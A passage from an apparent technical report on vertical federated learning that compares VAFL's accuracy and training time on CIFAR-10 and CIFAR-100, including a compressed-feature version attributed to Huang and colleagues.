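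With two parties and frozen ResNet-18 networks, VAFL reached 68.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without noise, compared with 67.44% for a linear model trained step by step. The test differs from Visa's in several ways, but it supports the view that freezing the networks caused much of the accuracy loss in Visa's test. A larger frozen network raised VAFL's accuracy to 82.64%. Any protocol that correctly solves the same equations would produce the same weights, so these scores depend more on the features than on the cryptography.

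Solving the equations directly helps most when there are many records. Using four times as many training images increased VAFL's training time by only 3%, while the step-by-step linear model took four times as long. The number of features matters more, because the work of solving the equations grows with the cube of that number. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a version in which each party uses all its features locally but only a compressed form of them in the joint calculation. With two parties, this version took 96% less time to train than their faster exact solver on CIFAR-10 and 89% less on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. With 16 parties, the same amount of compression lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.40% to 38.01%.
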